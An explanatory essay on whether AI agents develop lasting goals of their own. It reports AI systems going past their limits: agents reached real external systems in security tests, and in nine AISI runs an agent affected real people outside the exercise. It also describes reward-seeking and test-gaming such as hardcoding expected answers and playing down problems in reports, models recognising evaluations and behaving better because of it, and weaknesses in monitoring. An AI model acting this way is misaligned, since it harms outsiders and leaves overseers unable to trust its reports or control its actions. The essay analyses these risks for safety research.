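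The general strategy, reward-seeking, might be very rare before training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out how varied the training must then be for reward-seeking to dominate afterwards. In the model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The model can't be used to calculate how much variety a real AI's training would need.

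If the prediction is right, Drexler's mistake about specialists also affects his safety argument. A system trained on only one kind of task has little use for a general theory of what graders reward, but a model trained on many kinds could use such a theory in nearly all of them. But real care about the user's request could be just as useful. Under the framework, reward-seeking is more likely than that kind of care only if it scores better or starts out more common.

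A reward-seeker is not necessarily the kind of AI Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind. If it only wants a good score for the current attempt, it has nothing left to pursue once the attempt is over, much like one of Drexler's services. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking plausible partly because it is a simple goal that needs no further scheming. But an AI might also seek approval so that developers leave its other aims alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition covers both kinds, so o3's move towards the grader can't show whether a longer-lasting aim was behind it.

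An AI that cares only about scores can still be dangerous. An agent that tries to satisfy a careless grader will produce work that only looks right, and no one knows how it will behave if it concludes that nobody is grading. In the extreme case, it might try to take control of the grading process.

### Agents that went past their limits

Several agents exceeded their limits in security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems without permission. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that believed these instructions could have thought the systems were part of the exercise. These cases are better evidence of bad containment than of models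 knowingly breaking rules.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A second search covered about 481 million, including records of training and of other evaluations. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding all four incidents and no others as severe. Serious breaches of this kind therefore seem to have been very rare. However, the search could not detect misbehaviour that did not involve the internet, and it relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

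The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw more worrying behaviour from Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the agent took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available products.

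The simplest explanation is that the agent went too far in trying to finish its task. Drexler had warned that a limited goal is safe only if developers also limit resources and side effects, which a test with open internet access did not do. But the behaviour also resembles what Soares described, because the agent kept looking for ways to reach its target, even outside the exercise. The goal was bounded, but stopping once the task is complete does little to help outsiders whom an agent has already harmed.

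Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. If the improvement is real, it seems to contradict the prediction that such misbehaviour grows with ability. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved the models or the models noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Højmark and colleagues' study of reward-seeking gives an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and a grader as a test, and chose the users' style for that reason. So good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere.

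### A wrong goal or a muddle

If agents had acquired lasting goals of their own, their failures should point in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a trip costs £800, and a customer asks an agent for the price ten times. If it says £900 every time, the bias is 100, the variance is 0 and the mean squared error is 10,000. If it says £700 five times and £900 five times, its average is correct, so the bias is 0, but the variance is 10,000 and the mean squared error is the same. The first agent might be steering customers towards expensive hotels, while the second is just unreliable. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

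The researchers found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, even after controlling for task difficulty. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. This suggests that when agents fail at long tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than plots. It also counts against a simple version of Soares's argument, in which more capable agents working on longer tasks pursue a single aim more steadily.

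However, the measure compares separate attempts, and the danger Soares described could occur within a single attempt. An agent that goes beyond its limits in 9 runs and stays within them in 34, as in AISI's tests, is inconsistent overall, so much of its error would count as variance. It could still have pursued its target steadily for hours in each of the nine runs. A goal that appears only in rare circumstances would also look like noise in the average.

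*Hot Mess* also concerns errors, and cheating that completes the task may not count as one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples such as writing the expected test answers into a program, training on the questions from a test, and playing down problems in a report. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a motive to perform well in training and evaluations. An agent with that motive would consistently pursue high scores rather than money or survival.

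### Low risk because of limited ability

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' aims and the safeguards around them. The company lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise evaluations more often than it expects.

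In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

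The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, so the reviewers' criticism is more credible than praise would have been under the same terms. However, they could not inspect the models' behaviour themselves.

Limits on models' abilities do not last. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

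The low risk in July does little to settle the disagreement between Drexler and Soares, because both could explain it. Drexler would expect low risk from agents whose aims end with their tasks, and Soares would expect it from agents that are not yet good enough at overcoming obstacles. Their predictions differ for agents that could successfully resist a shutdown. Agents' abilities are growing quickly, so Anthropic will need better evidence about its models' aims before it can argue that the risk from much more capable models is also low.
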